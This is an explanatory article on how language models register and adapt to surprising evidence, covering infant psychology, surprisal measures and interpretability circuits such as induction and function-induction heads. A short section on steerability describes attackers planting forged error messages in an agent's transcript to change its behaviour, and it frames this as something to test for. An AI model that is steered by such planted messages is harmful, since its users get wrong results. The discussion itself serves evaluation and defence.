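# How Language Models Handle Surprising Evidence During a Task, and What It Means for Steering Them

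## What surprise is and how expectations are revised

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a task and tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, whose output it reads before choosing its next step. Sometimes the agent encounters something the model would not have predicted. For example, a tool stops working, a file contains figures that contradict what the model learned in training, or a sentence the model never wrote appears in its own transcript. Researchers study whether such a mismatch leaves a trace inside the network and how much of that trace affects behaviour. They also study whether outsiders can exploit the change in behaviour and whether overseers can monitor it.

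Suppose an agent is filling in missing postcodes for 500 delivery addresses by querying a lookup service. About one query in ten returns "no match" because the customer misspelled the street, and the agent marks those rows for a human to check. At row 200 the service loses most of its database, and nearly every query starts returning the same "no match" message. The agent may keep marking rows and report about 300 addresses as misspelled, or it may retry an address that worked ten minutes earlier, see that fail too, and switch to another source. Researchers now stage failures like this to test models, but psychologists have studied people in the same situation for much longer, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

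Words like "surprise", "expectation" and "belief", when applied to a language model, describe its behaviour and the probabilities it computes, and do not presuppose that it feels anything. Researchers who study infants work under a similar restriction, since a baby cannot report being surprised.

### What infants do when the impossible happens

The standard way to study infants' expectations is to stage an event that violates one and time how long the infant looks at it. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) used this method to challenge the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's claim that infants younger than about nine months do not understand that a hidden object still exists. Piaget's evidence was that they do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. But infants may know the toy is there and lack the coordination to search for it. Measuring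 how long they look avoids this problem because looking does not require that coordination.

The experimenters had 21 infants watch a wooden screen, hinged to the floor like a drawbridge, swing through 180 degrees until their looking time had fallen by half. Then they placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, it swung the full 180 degrees, as if the box were gone. The infants had already grown bored with the full swing, so if they simply preferred new sights, they should have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible one on all three pairs of trials. Another 22 infants watched the same two movements with the box out of the screen's path and showed no overall preference.

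In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) challenged this experiment. They varied which version of the event the infants got used to beforehand, and concluded that preferences for novel and familiar sights explained the looking times. Paulus (2022) argues that the whole method rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should abandon it.

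*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful evidence on the dispute, pooling 76 studies with 1,899 infants. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a small standardised effect of 0.29. Visual novelty alone added 1.7 seconds. The response to violations was smaller in older infants, while the response to visual novelty was larger in studies that let infants get fully used to the first event. If a single process drove both responses, the same factors should have affected both. One test for publication bias found signs of it in the violation effect and another found none, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller. These results do not settle what infants believe about the objects they see, but they make it hard to dismiss the literature as noise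 or as a preference for new sights.

Longer looking shows only that infants noticed something. *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) examined what they do next. Some 11-month-olds saw a toy roll towards a wall and turn up on the far side, while others saw the wall stop it. All had ten seconds to look at the outcome. The experimenter then showed that the toy made a sound, such as a squeak, and tested whether the infants connected the sound with the toy. Only those who had seen the violation showed signs of learning the connection. They showed no such benefit when the experimenter introduced a different toy after the violation. When infants handled the toys, those who had seen one pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen one hover in mid-air tended to drop it. Each group had only ten infants, and the dropping result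 just missed the usual threshold for significance.

Infants may bang a toy because they are searching for an explanation or because they are excited. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, tested these possibilities by repeating the trick with the wall and then turning the wall round. Infants who saw that it was solid explored the toy that had passed through it for 3.8 seconds longer than a new toy. Infants who saw a large hole in the wall showed no such preference, and explored the first toy for 1.6 seconds less than the new one. In a second sample of 20, the gap after seeing the hole was only 0.1 seconds in the same direction, and the difference from the solid-wall case was only marginally significant.

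An explanation can also come before the surprising event. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, describe a 1987 experiment in which a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in the screen's window. Infants looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same, unless the experimenter had shown them beforehand that there were two tall rabbits, one for each side. Perez and Feigenson point out that advance information may prevent a conflict from arising, whereas the hole in the wall has to resolve one that already exists. Similarly, an agent whose instructions warn of outages may see no conflict when one occurs, while an agent without that warning has to work out the outage for itself.

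### Schemas, and the ways of keeping them

The postcode agent's expectation that "no match" means a misspelt street belongs to a larger set of expectations about how lookups go. Psychologists call such an organised set a schema. Piaget used "assimilation" for fitting an experience into an existing schema and "accommodation" for changing the schema to fit the experience.

The tendency towards assimilation can be strong. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) flashed playing cards at 28 students, for ten milliseconds at first and then for longer and longer until the student named the card correctly twice in a row. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to identify a normal card and 114 for a trick card, and they still failed to identify about one trick card in ten when it was shown for a full second.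 All but one student at some point mistook a trick card for a normal one, for example reporting the red six of spades as an ordinary six of spades or a six of hearts. Half saw red spades or clubs as a compromise colour, such as purple or rusty black. Sixteen were temporarily unable to make sense of what they saw, including one who said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

Some students reported that something was wrong before they could tell what it was. Six complained, correctly, that the symbols were upside down. They were calling black hearts "spades", and the two suits point opposite ways. Four of the six later recognised the card, but two never did, although they had noticed that the symbols were upside down. Another student called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row. Bruner and Postman thought the cause was partial confirmation, since a heart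 looks rather like a spade. Experience with trick cards made them much easier to recognise. A trick card that came first took 360 milliseconds to recognise, one that followed another trick card took 230, and one that followed two or three took 84. Practice on normal cards did not help with trick cards.

Bruner and Postman interpreted these results as resistance to the unexpected, but that interpretation is in doubt. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome and findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". Slow recognition can also be explained without resistance, because anyone who has seen thousands of black spades and no red ones should want more evidence before reporting a red one.

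A third response lies between assimilating and accommodating. In immunisation a person registers the conflict but strips it of its force. *A Revised Framework for the Investigation of Expectation Update Versus Maintenance* (2021), which sets out a model of violated expectations called ViolEx 2.0, divides it into two kinds, according to whether the person discredits the observation or redefines the expectation so that the observation no longer counts against it. The framework also has a place for experimentation, meaning action whose purpose is to get informative evidence whichever way it points. (ViolEx uses "assimilation" for something else, acting so as to make the expected outcome likelier. Piaget's sense is the more useful one for models.)

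| Response | What the postcode agent does |
|---|---|
| Assimilation | Marks each failed row as another misspelt street |
| Immunisation, by discrediting the observation | Puts the failures down to a passing network glitch and carries on |
| Immunisation, by redefining the expectation | Decides that the service is reliable "for standard addresses" and that these are not standard |
| Accommodation | Concludes that the service has broken and uses another source |
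| Experimentation | Queries an address that worked earlier |

The first two rows overlap, because a biased reading of a discrepant event can count as either. Accommodation is not always the right response. A working service sometimes returns "no match", and an agent that abandoned its tools at the first failure would get little done. How far one observation should move a belief can be calculated.

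### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Two quantities go by the name of surprise. Surprisal measures how improbable an observation x was:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ P(x)

With a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one. Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves beliefs. If h ranges over the hypotheses an observer entertains, it is the divergence of the beliefs after x from the beliefs before:

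Bayesian surprise(x) = Σ P(h | x) · log₂ [ P(h | x) / P(h) ]

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the service working and 0.1 to it being broken. A query fails 10% of the time if the service is working and 90% of the time if it is broken. The probability of a failure is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so one failure has a surprisal of about 2.5 bits. The two hypotheses contribute equally to that 0.18, so the failure raises the probability that the service is broken from 0.1 to 0.5. The Bayesian surprise is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits.

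Now suppose a query returns one of 1,024 equally likely reference strings. The string's surprisal is 10 bits, four times that of the failure. But a working service and a broken one were equally likely to return it, so it doesn't change the belief about whether the service works, and its Bayesian surprise is zero.

The two measures also come apart as failures pile up:

| Failure in a row | Surprisal (bits) | Probability of "broken" afterwards | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
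|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.47 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Third | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The third failure is hardly surprising, but by then the case for switching tools is overwhelming, so an agent that reacted only to improbable events would react at the wrong time.

Bayesian surprise equals surprisal minus the surprisal that would remain if the true hypothesis were known, averaged over the updated beliefs. For the first failure that is 2.474 − 1.737 = 0.737 bits, and for the random string it is 10 − 10 = 0. The subtracted term is noise that none of the hypotheses explains, and psycholinguists often leave it out. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) quotes an influential statement that a word's surprisal equals the work of updating beliefs about the structure behind a sentence. That holds exactly when each candidate structure determines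 the words, so that there is nothing to subtract. It does not hold for a flaky tool, whose results vary even when the true hypothesis is known.

Surprisal depends on what assigns the probabilities. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, for any pattern of human reading difficulty there is some language model whose surprisal fits it. The claim that surprisal explains difficulty therefore predicts nothing until researchers choose the model on independent grounds. When the reader is itself a language model, they can use its own output probabilities, though these don't show that surprisal causes what the model does next. Bayesian surprise is harder to measure because a model outputs probabilities for words, not for hypotheses such as "the service has broken". Researchers have to infer the probabilities of hypotheses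 from the model's behavior, its answers, or its internal activations.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it will come next. The surprisal of the token that actually follows is calculated from the probability the model gave it.

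Applying the same conversion at intermediate layers gives a rough view of how a prediction forms. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues did this with three small models as they completed sentences. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the strength of the predictions changed sharply between the last two layers, while in Pythia it grew gradually. Yet the final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92. Models with similar measures of surprise may still compute their predictions differently, so a finding about one model's internals may not apply to another's.

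An attention head compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and brings forward information from those it weights most heavily. This is how a "no match" at row 203 can affect what the agent writes at row 204. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes only from material in the prompt, the text the model reads. The best-known way to produce it is with demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt to show how to respond.

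A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers call a direction in these activations a feature if it responds to one recognisable thing, such as error messages. Like an infant's longer look, a feature that becomes active at every error message is evidence that something registered. To find out whether behaviour depends on a component, researchers use ablation, which means removing the component's output or replacing it with a neutral value, then running the model again. If the agent no longer switches services after a few heads are ablated, those heads probably belong to the circuit, the small set of connected components that produces the switch. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen vector, called a steering vector, to the activations and see whether behaviour shifts. The vector is often the average activation on one kind of text minus the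 average on another.

### Steerability

Steerability is how readily instructions, evidence or interventions change a model's behaviour. People want it when the change is warranted, but it is a weakness when the instruction comes from an intruder or the evidence is false.

A single score for how often an agent changes its behaviour can't distinguish warranted responsiveness from susceptibility to manipulation. Suppose testers give two agents 100 real breakdowns and 100 forged ones, in which an attacker plants error messages while the service works normally. The first agent switches tools in 90 of the real cases and 10 of the forged ones, and the second does the reverse. Both switch in 100 of the 200 cases, so by that count they are equally steerable, even though the first responds correctly in 180 cases and the second in only 20. Testing on only one kind of case is no better, because an agent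 that switches at every error message would score perfectly on real breakdowns, and one that ignores them all would score perfectly on forged ones. Responsiveness and susceptibility therefore need separate measurements, preferably on cases that look alike on the surface.

A failure changed the postcode agent's belief because a broken service was nine times as likely to produce one as a working service. If anyone with access to the transcript can insert the same message whatever state the service is in, that ratio falls towards one, and the warranted change in belief falls towards zero, as it did with the random string. The agent has to judge both what the message would mean if it were genuine and how likely it is to be genuine, and it can be good at the first but very bad at the second.

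## How the network registers a mismatch and turns it into a rule

Researchers mostly use sentences to test whether a network registers surprise, because they can change one word and keep the rest. For example, "The baker near the school bakes bread" becomes "The baker near the school bakes sunlight". If the activations differ consistently across many such pairs, the network has registered the odd word. The postcode agent also has to turn a run of odd results into a new rule about the lookup service. The most detailed account of how a network might do that comes from a much simpler task, in which a model reads sums whose answers are all one too high.

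### Where violations become readable

A network's layers process text one after another, so a violation might become detectable in an early layer or a late one. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, compared three kinds of violation in three older 12-layer models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Some sentences had grammatical errors, such as "The cats won't eating the food". Others broke a rule of meaning, such as a plane that "laughed on the runway". The rest described something possible but unlikely, such as a customer serving a waitress. These models compute word probabilities only at the last layer, so the researchers needed a substitute for surprisal that would work at every layer. For each layer, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors from 1,000 ordinary sentences, then measured how improbable a new sentence's vectors were under that distribution.

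In RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three models, grammatical errors stood out at earlier layers than errors of meaning. Unlikely events did not stand out at any intermediate layer, yet the model's final outputs were about as accurate on them as on the two kinds of error. The network must therefore have held the information in a form this method missed. In the lowest layers, the method also mostly tracked how rare a word was.

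Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, looked for violations of meaning in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers that reads strictly from left to right. The title refers to the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a person meets a word that doesn't fit. They used 1,520 sentences, half of which ended in an impossible object like the baker's sunlight. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to distinguish the two kinds of sentence using the layer's activations. A probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random violation above a random normal sentence, so guessing would score 0.5. Only layers 18 to 30 reliably beat chance, and the best score was 0.723, at layer 22.

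That score is modest, and the probe used only one number per sentence, the average of all the activations in a layer. Its failure in the lower layers therefore shows only that the averages were similar. A second measure, the number of independent directions the activations spread across, did separate the two kinds of sentence in layers 1 to 6. The violation was always the last word, and each profession was always paired with the same impossible object, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise nouns like "sunlight" and "gravity".

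The order "grammar first, meaning later" refers to depth in the network and doesn't indicate how strongly the network reacts. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found higher surprisal at the output for violations of meaning than for violations of grammar in every model tested.

If a network had one feature that responded to anything ungrammatical, surprise would be easier to monitor. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched for such detectors in six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, across 13 kinds of grammatical rule. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands, ideally with one meaning each. They picked the features that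 were most active on ungrammatical sentences compared with matched grammatical ones, and switched them off. If these features were true detectors, switching them off should make the ungrammatical sentences more probable, hardly change the probability of the grammatical ones, and affect the ungrammatical sentences more than the grammatical ones.

The first prediction held for between 6 and 13 of the rules in each model, but all three predictions held for only one rule, in GPT-2. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, switching the features off raised the log-probability of the faulty sentences by 0.26 and that of the correct ones by 0.23, so these features affected the probability of sentences in general. No feature responded to all 13 kinds of violation. A detector could still exist in a form that sparse autoencoders miss, such as one spread over several layers.

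Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, point out that probes often pick up information the model doesn't use, so they intervened on features directly. They studied garden-path sentences, which seem to have one structure and turn out to have another. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma would make the bill the thing signed, whereas "was" would make it the subject of a new clause. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, features for both readings were active at once, so the model didn't have to build the second reading from nothing when the surprising word came. Turning up the features for "subject" and turning off those for "object" reversed the model's preferred continuation, while changing random features did nothing.

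Those features did not help with every task. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma-2 2B complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked whether the boy fed the chicken. The model answered 83% of the questions correctly for one sentence type and 71% for another. But the features behind its answers overlapped by at most 0.2% with those behind its word predictions, and altering the word-prediction features barely changed the answers. The circuits the researchers recovered were incomplete, so they may have missed some connection. Still, the same evidence can shape the next word and have little influence on a later answer, which is a good reason to check what the model uses a feature for when a probe finds one.

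### Induction heads

Starting from a behaviour and tracing it backwards avoids this problem. Researchers had already done this for the simplest kind of learning from a prompt, which is repeating a pattern. Suppose a text says "Flight QX 417 is delayed" and later "Passengers for flight QX". A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "417" also records that "QX" came before it. When "QX" appears again, a head in a later layer attends to "417", because it followed the earlier "QX", and makes it more probable as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the earlier head a previous-token head and the later one an induction head, and write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The mechanism works for any A and B, so a model can use it on a flight number that never appeared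 in its training data.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that looser versions of this circuit, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones, produce most in-context learning in large models. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large ones. Later work supports this caution. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and found that copying from the prompt got worse. Ablating the MLP in the same layer, the component that transforms each position's vector separately, reduced copying at least as much. In the smallest model, the drop was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs.

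An ordinary induction head has a more basic limitation here. It can repeat a surprising answer but can't work out a new one.

### Sums that are always one too high

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". A model will answer 6 if it keeps to what it learned in training and 7 if it adopts the pattern. All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned the pattern to a useful degree and did better with more examples. In the main behavioural test, the correct shifted answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't copy it. Two models did better when the researchers let it appear. One was Gemma-2 9B, whose internals they went on to analyse, so copying probably helps that model when it is available.

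Gemma-2 9B has 42 layers with 16 attention heads each. To find which of these 672 heads produce the "+1", Ye and colleagues used path patching, which works like this:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and on the odd prompt (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=), and save the activations.
2. Run the odd prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the ordinary prompt.
3. Let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final output or a particular later head.
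4. See whether the answer moves from 7 back towards 6.

The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Let D be the score of 6 minus the score of 7. The effect of a replacement is then

share restored = (D_patched − D_odd) / (D_ordinary − D_odd)

A share of 0% means that the path made no difference, and 100% means that cutting it brought back the ordinary preference entirely. (Ye and colleagues write the same quantity with a minus sign.) Ten heads had a direct effect on the output of more than 2%. One head in layer 39 accounted for 27% by itself. The researchers then made these heads the destinations and looked for earlier heads that fed them. They ended up with 18 heads in three groups:

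| Group | Heads and layers | Where they get information | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8, in layers 29–38 | At each example's answer, from the "=" just before it | Register that the answer differs from the expected one |
| Function-induction heads | 6, in layers 25–39 | At the final "=", from the answers in the examples | Carry "+1" to the new sum |
| Consolidation heads | 4, in layers 40–41 | From the current token and the start of the text | Settle the final answer |

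In the proposed sequence, the lower layers first compute 2 as the likely next token at the "=" in "1+1=", but the next token is 3. At the position of that 3, previous-token heads bring in information from the "=", so both the expected and actual answers are available there. When the model reaches "3+3=", its lower layers compute 6. Function-induction heads then take the discrepancy from the earlier answers and add "+1" to the residual stream, and consolidation heads finalize the answer.

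The first two groups are arranged much like the pair of heads in ordinary induction, but they carry an operation instead of a token. That the previous-token heads "register a discrepancy" is still a hypothesis. Patching shows that the heads matter and where they get their information, but Ye and colleagues inferred what that information is from the heads' positions and the similarity to induction heads.

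If the hypothesis is right, the network should compute the ordinary sum in earlier layers and add the 1 in later ones. The researchers checked this by converting the output of intermediate layers into predictions, as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues did with their small models. With 16 examples in the prompt, the ordinary and odd prompts produced similar predictions up to about layer 25, then diverged. The lead of 6 over 7 fell sharply after layer 38, which fits the large effect of the head in layer 39.

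This timing suggests that the mismatch in the circuit differs from surprisal. After 16 examples, the model usually predicts the shifted answer, so that answer is no longer improbable, but the lower layers still compute the ordinary sum. If the previous-token heads compare that sum with what follows, they can keep detecting a difference long after the model's output has adapted. Surprisal fades with repetition, as it did for the postcode agent.

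### What happens without the heads

Ye and colleagues then removed the six function-induction heads by replacing their outputs with those they produced on ordinary sums. With 16 examples, the complete model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. Without the six heads, it never gave the shifted answer but scored 100% on standard addition. Removing six random heads made little difference.

This kind of replacement could do more than remove the "+1", because on ordinary sums most of these heads contribute something useful, and together they support the ordinary answer. The researchers therefore also set the heads' outputs to zero, and separately to an average, and got the same result. Removing the eight previous-token heads had nearly as strong an effect. Accuracy on the shifted sums fell from 86% to 4%, while the share of ordinary answers rose from 11% to 96%.

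These results establish that the 18 heads are necessary for the behaviour, but they are not sufficient to reproduce it. With the whole network running, D was 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on odd ones, where a negative value means that 7 scores higher than the ordinary answer. With the other attention heads knocked out, D on the odd prompts was 0.56. Ye and colleagues count this as recovering 78.4% of the effect, since (7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 0.784. But 0.56 is positive, so with only the 18 heads active, the ordinary answer still scores slightly higher on average.

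The listed heads also don't explain where one of the function-induction heads gets its information. That head is in layer 25, while the eight previous-token heads are all in layer 29 or above. Information moves upwards through the layers, so the head in layer 25 can't receive anything from them. The MLPs may be involved, because a preliminary experiment found that they also mattered at several positions, but Ye and colleagues did not analyse them further.

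### A rule written in pieces

To see what each head contributes, the researchers took its output from the odd sums and added it to a prompt with no arithmetic in it, such as "2=2, 3=?". The model should normally answer 3, but if the head carries "+1", adding its output should push the answer towards 4. They repeated this for all ten digits and recorded how the score of every possible answer changed.

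When Ye and colleagues added up the outputs of all nine heads, the combined effect was "+1", though no single head cleanly added one. If x is the number in the question, the strongest head raised the score of x + 1. Another raised the scores of all digits greater than x, a third lowered the score of x, and a fourth lowered the score of x − 1. The last two were among three weaker heads that had fallen below the original 2% threshold.

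The researchers then varied the size of the shift. Some heads changed their output to match, and one in layer 25 seemed to specialise in shifts of two in either direction. Others suppressed the usual answer, x, whether the examples were off by −2, −1, 1 or 2. Part of the circuit therefore works like a general signal against the usual answer, while other parts supply the replacement. The general signal is more interesting for the broader question about surprise, because it could apply to many situations in which "add one" doesn't.

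The results for the other two groups were less clear in the same test. The previous-token heads together raised x + 1, as the hypothesis predicts, but also raised x − 1. Ye and colleagues suspect they lost some information by averaging the outputs over several answers and moving them into such a different prompt. The consolidation heads as a group raised x and lowered x + 1, which works against the function-induction heads. They may balance the two answers against each other, but the researchers say they don't know exactly what these heads do or why they emerge.

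### How much of the circuit is shared

If these heads only handled one strange kind of addition, they would say little about how models adapt. So Ye and colleagues removed the same six heads during four other tasks:

- Off-by-two addition, in which 4+3 becomes 9.
- Multiple-choice exam questions with every correct letter moved on by one, so that B becomes C.
- A Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet, such as c with e.
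- Addition in base 8, in which 25+16 becomes 43.

Without the six heads, the model lost much of its ability to give the shifted answer in all four tasks and mostly went back to the ordinary one. The two tasks with letters depended only partly on these heads, as the model still got 12% of the shifted exam questions and 36% of the cipher right without them. Removing the three weaker heads too brought both scores close to zero, so those three may matter more for letters than for numbers.

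The four tasks are similar, though. Each shifts a familiar answer along a sequence, and Ye and colleagues say they tested only such shifts, in artificial tasks. The circuit is shared in the sense that it can shift both digits and letters. This doesn't show that the same heads would respond to a broken lookup service, where the new rule is about which source to trust and doesn't involve a shift.

Earlier researchers had found other heads that carry tasks from examples to a new question. The output of these "function-vector heads" can make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, even when the prompt contains no examples of it. In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, the ten strongest of these heads are in layers 9 to 16. The function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, and no head is on both lists. Ye and colleagues suggest that function-induction heads are a special case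 of the same general mechanism, and that they appear late because the model has to compute the sum before it can add 1. The two groups also selected their heads differently, and patching directly to the output tends to favour heads near the end. Still, this evidence suggests that the model doesn't use a single set of heads for every rule it picks up from a prompt.

Base-8 addition shows what the learned rule leaves out. In base 8, digits run from 0 to 7, so 13+35 is 50, because 3+5 makes one eight and nothing left over. Decimal addition gives 48. If neither column carries, as in 60+16=76, the two systems agree. A model could therefore get many two-digit sums right by doing ordinary addition and adding two whenever the units carry. Ye and colleagues gave the model 32 examples and tested 100 sums of each type:

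| Type of sum | Example, with the decimal answer | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment needed | 60+16=76 (76) | Adjusted anyway in 7% |
| Both digits need changing | 13+35=50 (48) | Changed neither in 68% and only one in 16% |
| Only the last digit needs changing | 25+16=43 (41) | Changed neither in 83% |

Without the six heads, the model never adjusted anything. The circuit can supply "+2", but the model rarely learned when to apply it. The postcode agent faces the same difficulty if its lookup service has broken for only some regions, because a single verdict on the whole service would make it either discard good results or keep bad ones.

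Other researchers had identified heads that copy false answers from demonstrations and suggested disabling them to protect models from misleading examples. Ye and colleagues warn that disabling such heads may also remove useful abilities, since the heads in the circuit they studied help with ciphers and base-8 sums.

### Evidence from other models

Ye and colleagues also found all three groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, although the consolidation heads were weaker and less consistent in Mistral. The three groups are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model. However, all the models whose internals they analyzed had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

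Larger models can learn altered arithmetic. In *MatheMagic* (2025), GPT-5 got steadily better at it as it saw more examples, up to about 32. The paper suggests that the model used its written reasoning to work out the rule. If so, it may state the rule in words and then follow that statement, which need not involve a function-induction circuit. Qwen2.5 72B was much worse at inferring a rule than at applying one. On questions for which the ordinary answer was wrong, it got 44% right after 512 examples and 82% right when given the rule without examples.

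Some evidence from other tasks suggests that a rule learned from the prompt takes effect late in the network. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B examples of pseudoscientific rules and looked for individual MLP units that became more active and favoured the false answer. The strongest were in the last three layers. However, the search covered only layers 24 to 35, so it could not have found early units, and resetting the top 50 units moved the margin between the true and false answers by only 0.07. These results support a small contribution from late layers, with most of the effect coming from elsewhere.

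### When the examples are ambiguous

Off-by-one sums all follow the same rule, but real evidence is usually less consistent, and a model has to combine examples that differ in how much they reveal. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-2 2B does this in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, using five simple tasks that included naming capitals and putting verbs into the past tense. They blocked information from flowing between chosen positions in the prompt and measured how well the model still performed.

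The simplest circuit treats each example separately. The position of each answer collects information from its own question, and the end of the prompt collects the results from all the answers. This was nearly enough for three tasks, but on the other two, accuracy fell below 60% of the full model's. With ten examples, adding connections between examples recovered at least 90% of the full model's performance. The same connections had this effect in the versions of the model with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, so this finding, unlike the off-by-one circuit, has support well above 9 billion.

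Connections between examples mattered most when some examples were ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so the pair "put, put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". Like the random reference string, this pair shouldn't move the model towards either hypothesis. One pair like "walk, walked" rules out copying, so three clear examples out of ten should be enough to identify the task. The full model got 95% right when the other seven were ambiguous. The circuit that treats examples separately got only 56%, compared with 93% on the usual version of the task, and most of its mistakes were copies. It behaved as though each ambiguous example were evidence for copying. With more connections between examples, accuracy rose back to 90%.

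The connections could help by changing how the network represents the ambiguous examples or by strengthening the clear ones. To find out which, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information that the end of the prompt received from each kind of example. Replacing it for the ambiguous examples made little difference. Replacing it for the clear examples reduced accuracy drastically, even though the new activations came from good past-tense pairs in a prompt with no ambiguous ones. So a clear example among ambiguous ones must carry something extra that lets it override them.

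This circuit also differs from classic induction, in which a head looks for an earlier token that matches the current one. Gemma instead pooled information about the task from all the examples. The end of the prompt did not favour examples that resembled the question, and swapping in different words barely affected accuracy on any of the five tasks.

### Filling the slots of a stored template

Another proposal is that a model reuses a familiar structure with new contents, whereas function induction changes a familiar answer. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea with clone-structured causal graphs, which are much simpler than transformers and easier to inspect. These graphs store sequences as paths through hidden states. Each token can have several states, so "bank" lies on different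 paths in "river bank" and "bank robber".

Suppose the graph has learned to reverse the list A B C D E. The path gives it a schema for opening a bracket, going through five items, closing the bracket, and going through the same items backwards. The letters are only the current contents of five slots. The graph then receives a new list, P Q R S T, followed by T S R Q P. For every position, the algorithm calculates how probable each token is given all the others in the prompt. The brackets appear where the graph predicts them, so they become anchors and stay fixed. Where the graph assigns a high probability to A but the prompt contains P, the slot becomes a candidate for rebinding. The algorithm then updates the contents of those slots and leaves the paths unchanged.

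Swaminathan and colleagues' algorithm uses surprise to find where to make a change, but surprise doesn't show which schema is right. The brackets fit several stored operations, including reversing a list and rotating it by one place, so the algorithm tries new contents in every schema that fits. Reversal requires the first slot to hold P both times it comes up, while rotation would require it to hold P in the first list and another letter in the second. Only reversal gives consistent contents, so the algorithm selects it, usually after a single round of updating. Without rebinding, the graph could not find the correct operation even from a complete example, because the tokens were new to it.

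The same method also absorbed new words. A graph trained on English text processed a sentence about not having found life on "other terras", then put "terras" in the slot for "planets" and used it in another sentence about things that go around the sun. In Piaget's terms, this is closer to assimilation than to accommodation, since the schema's structure stays the same. But unlike Bruner and Postman's students with the trick cards, the graph keeps the unexpected token as it is.

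Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that transformers could do the same, with attention selecting among stored templates and filling their slots without any change to the weights, but this is a conjecture. The closest evidence from a large model is in Yang, Campbell and colleagues' *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which examined Llama3-70B as it inferred abstract rules. Some heads in early layers converted tokens into variables based on how the tokens were related, much as A B A can stand for any sequence whose third item repeats the first. Heads in the middle layers predicted the next variable, and heads in later layers retrieved the token for that variable. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found that transformers trained from scratch on a similar task also developed heads that convert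 tokens into variables.

These variables resemble slots, and the middle heads perform a more abstract form of induction, like the heads Ye and colleagues describe. But the heads in Llama3-70B assign variables based on the relations between tokens. That account doesn't require a token to be surprising first, so it supports the idea of templates more than the idea that surprise triggers slot filling.

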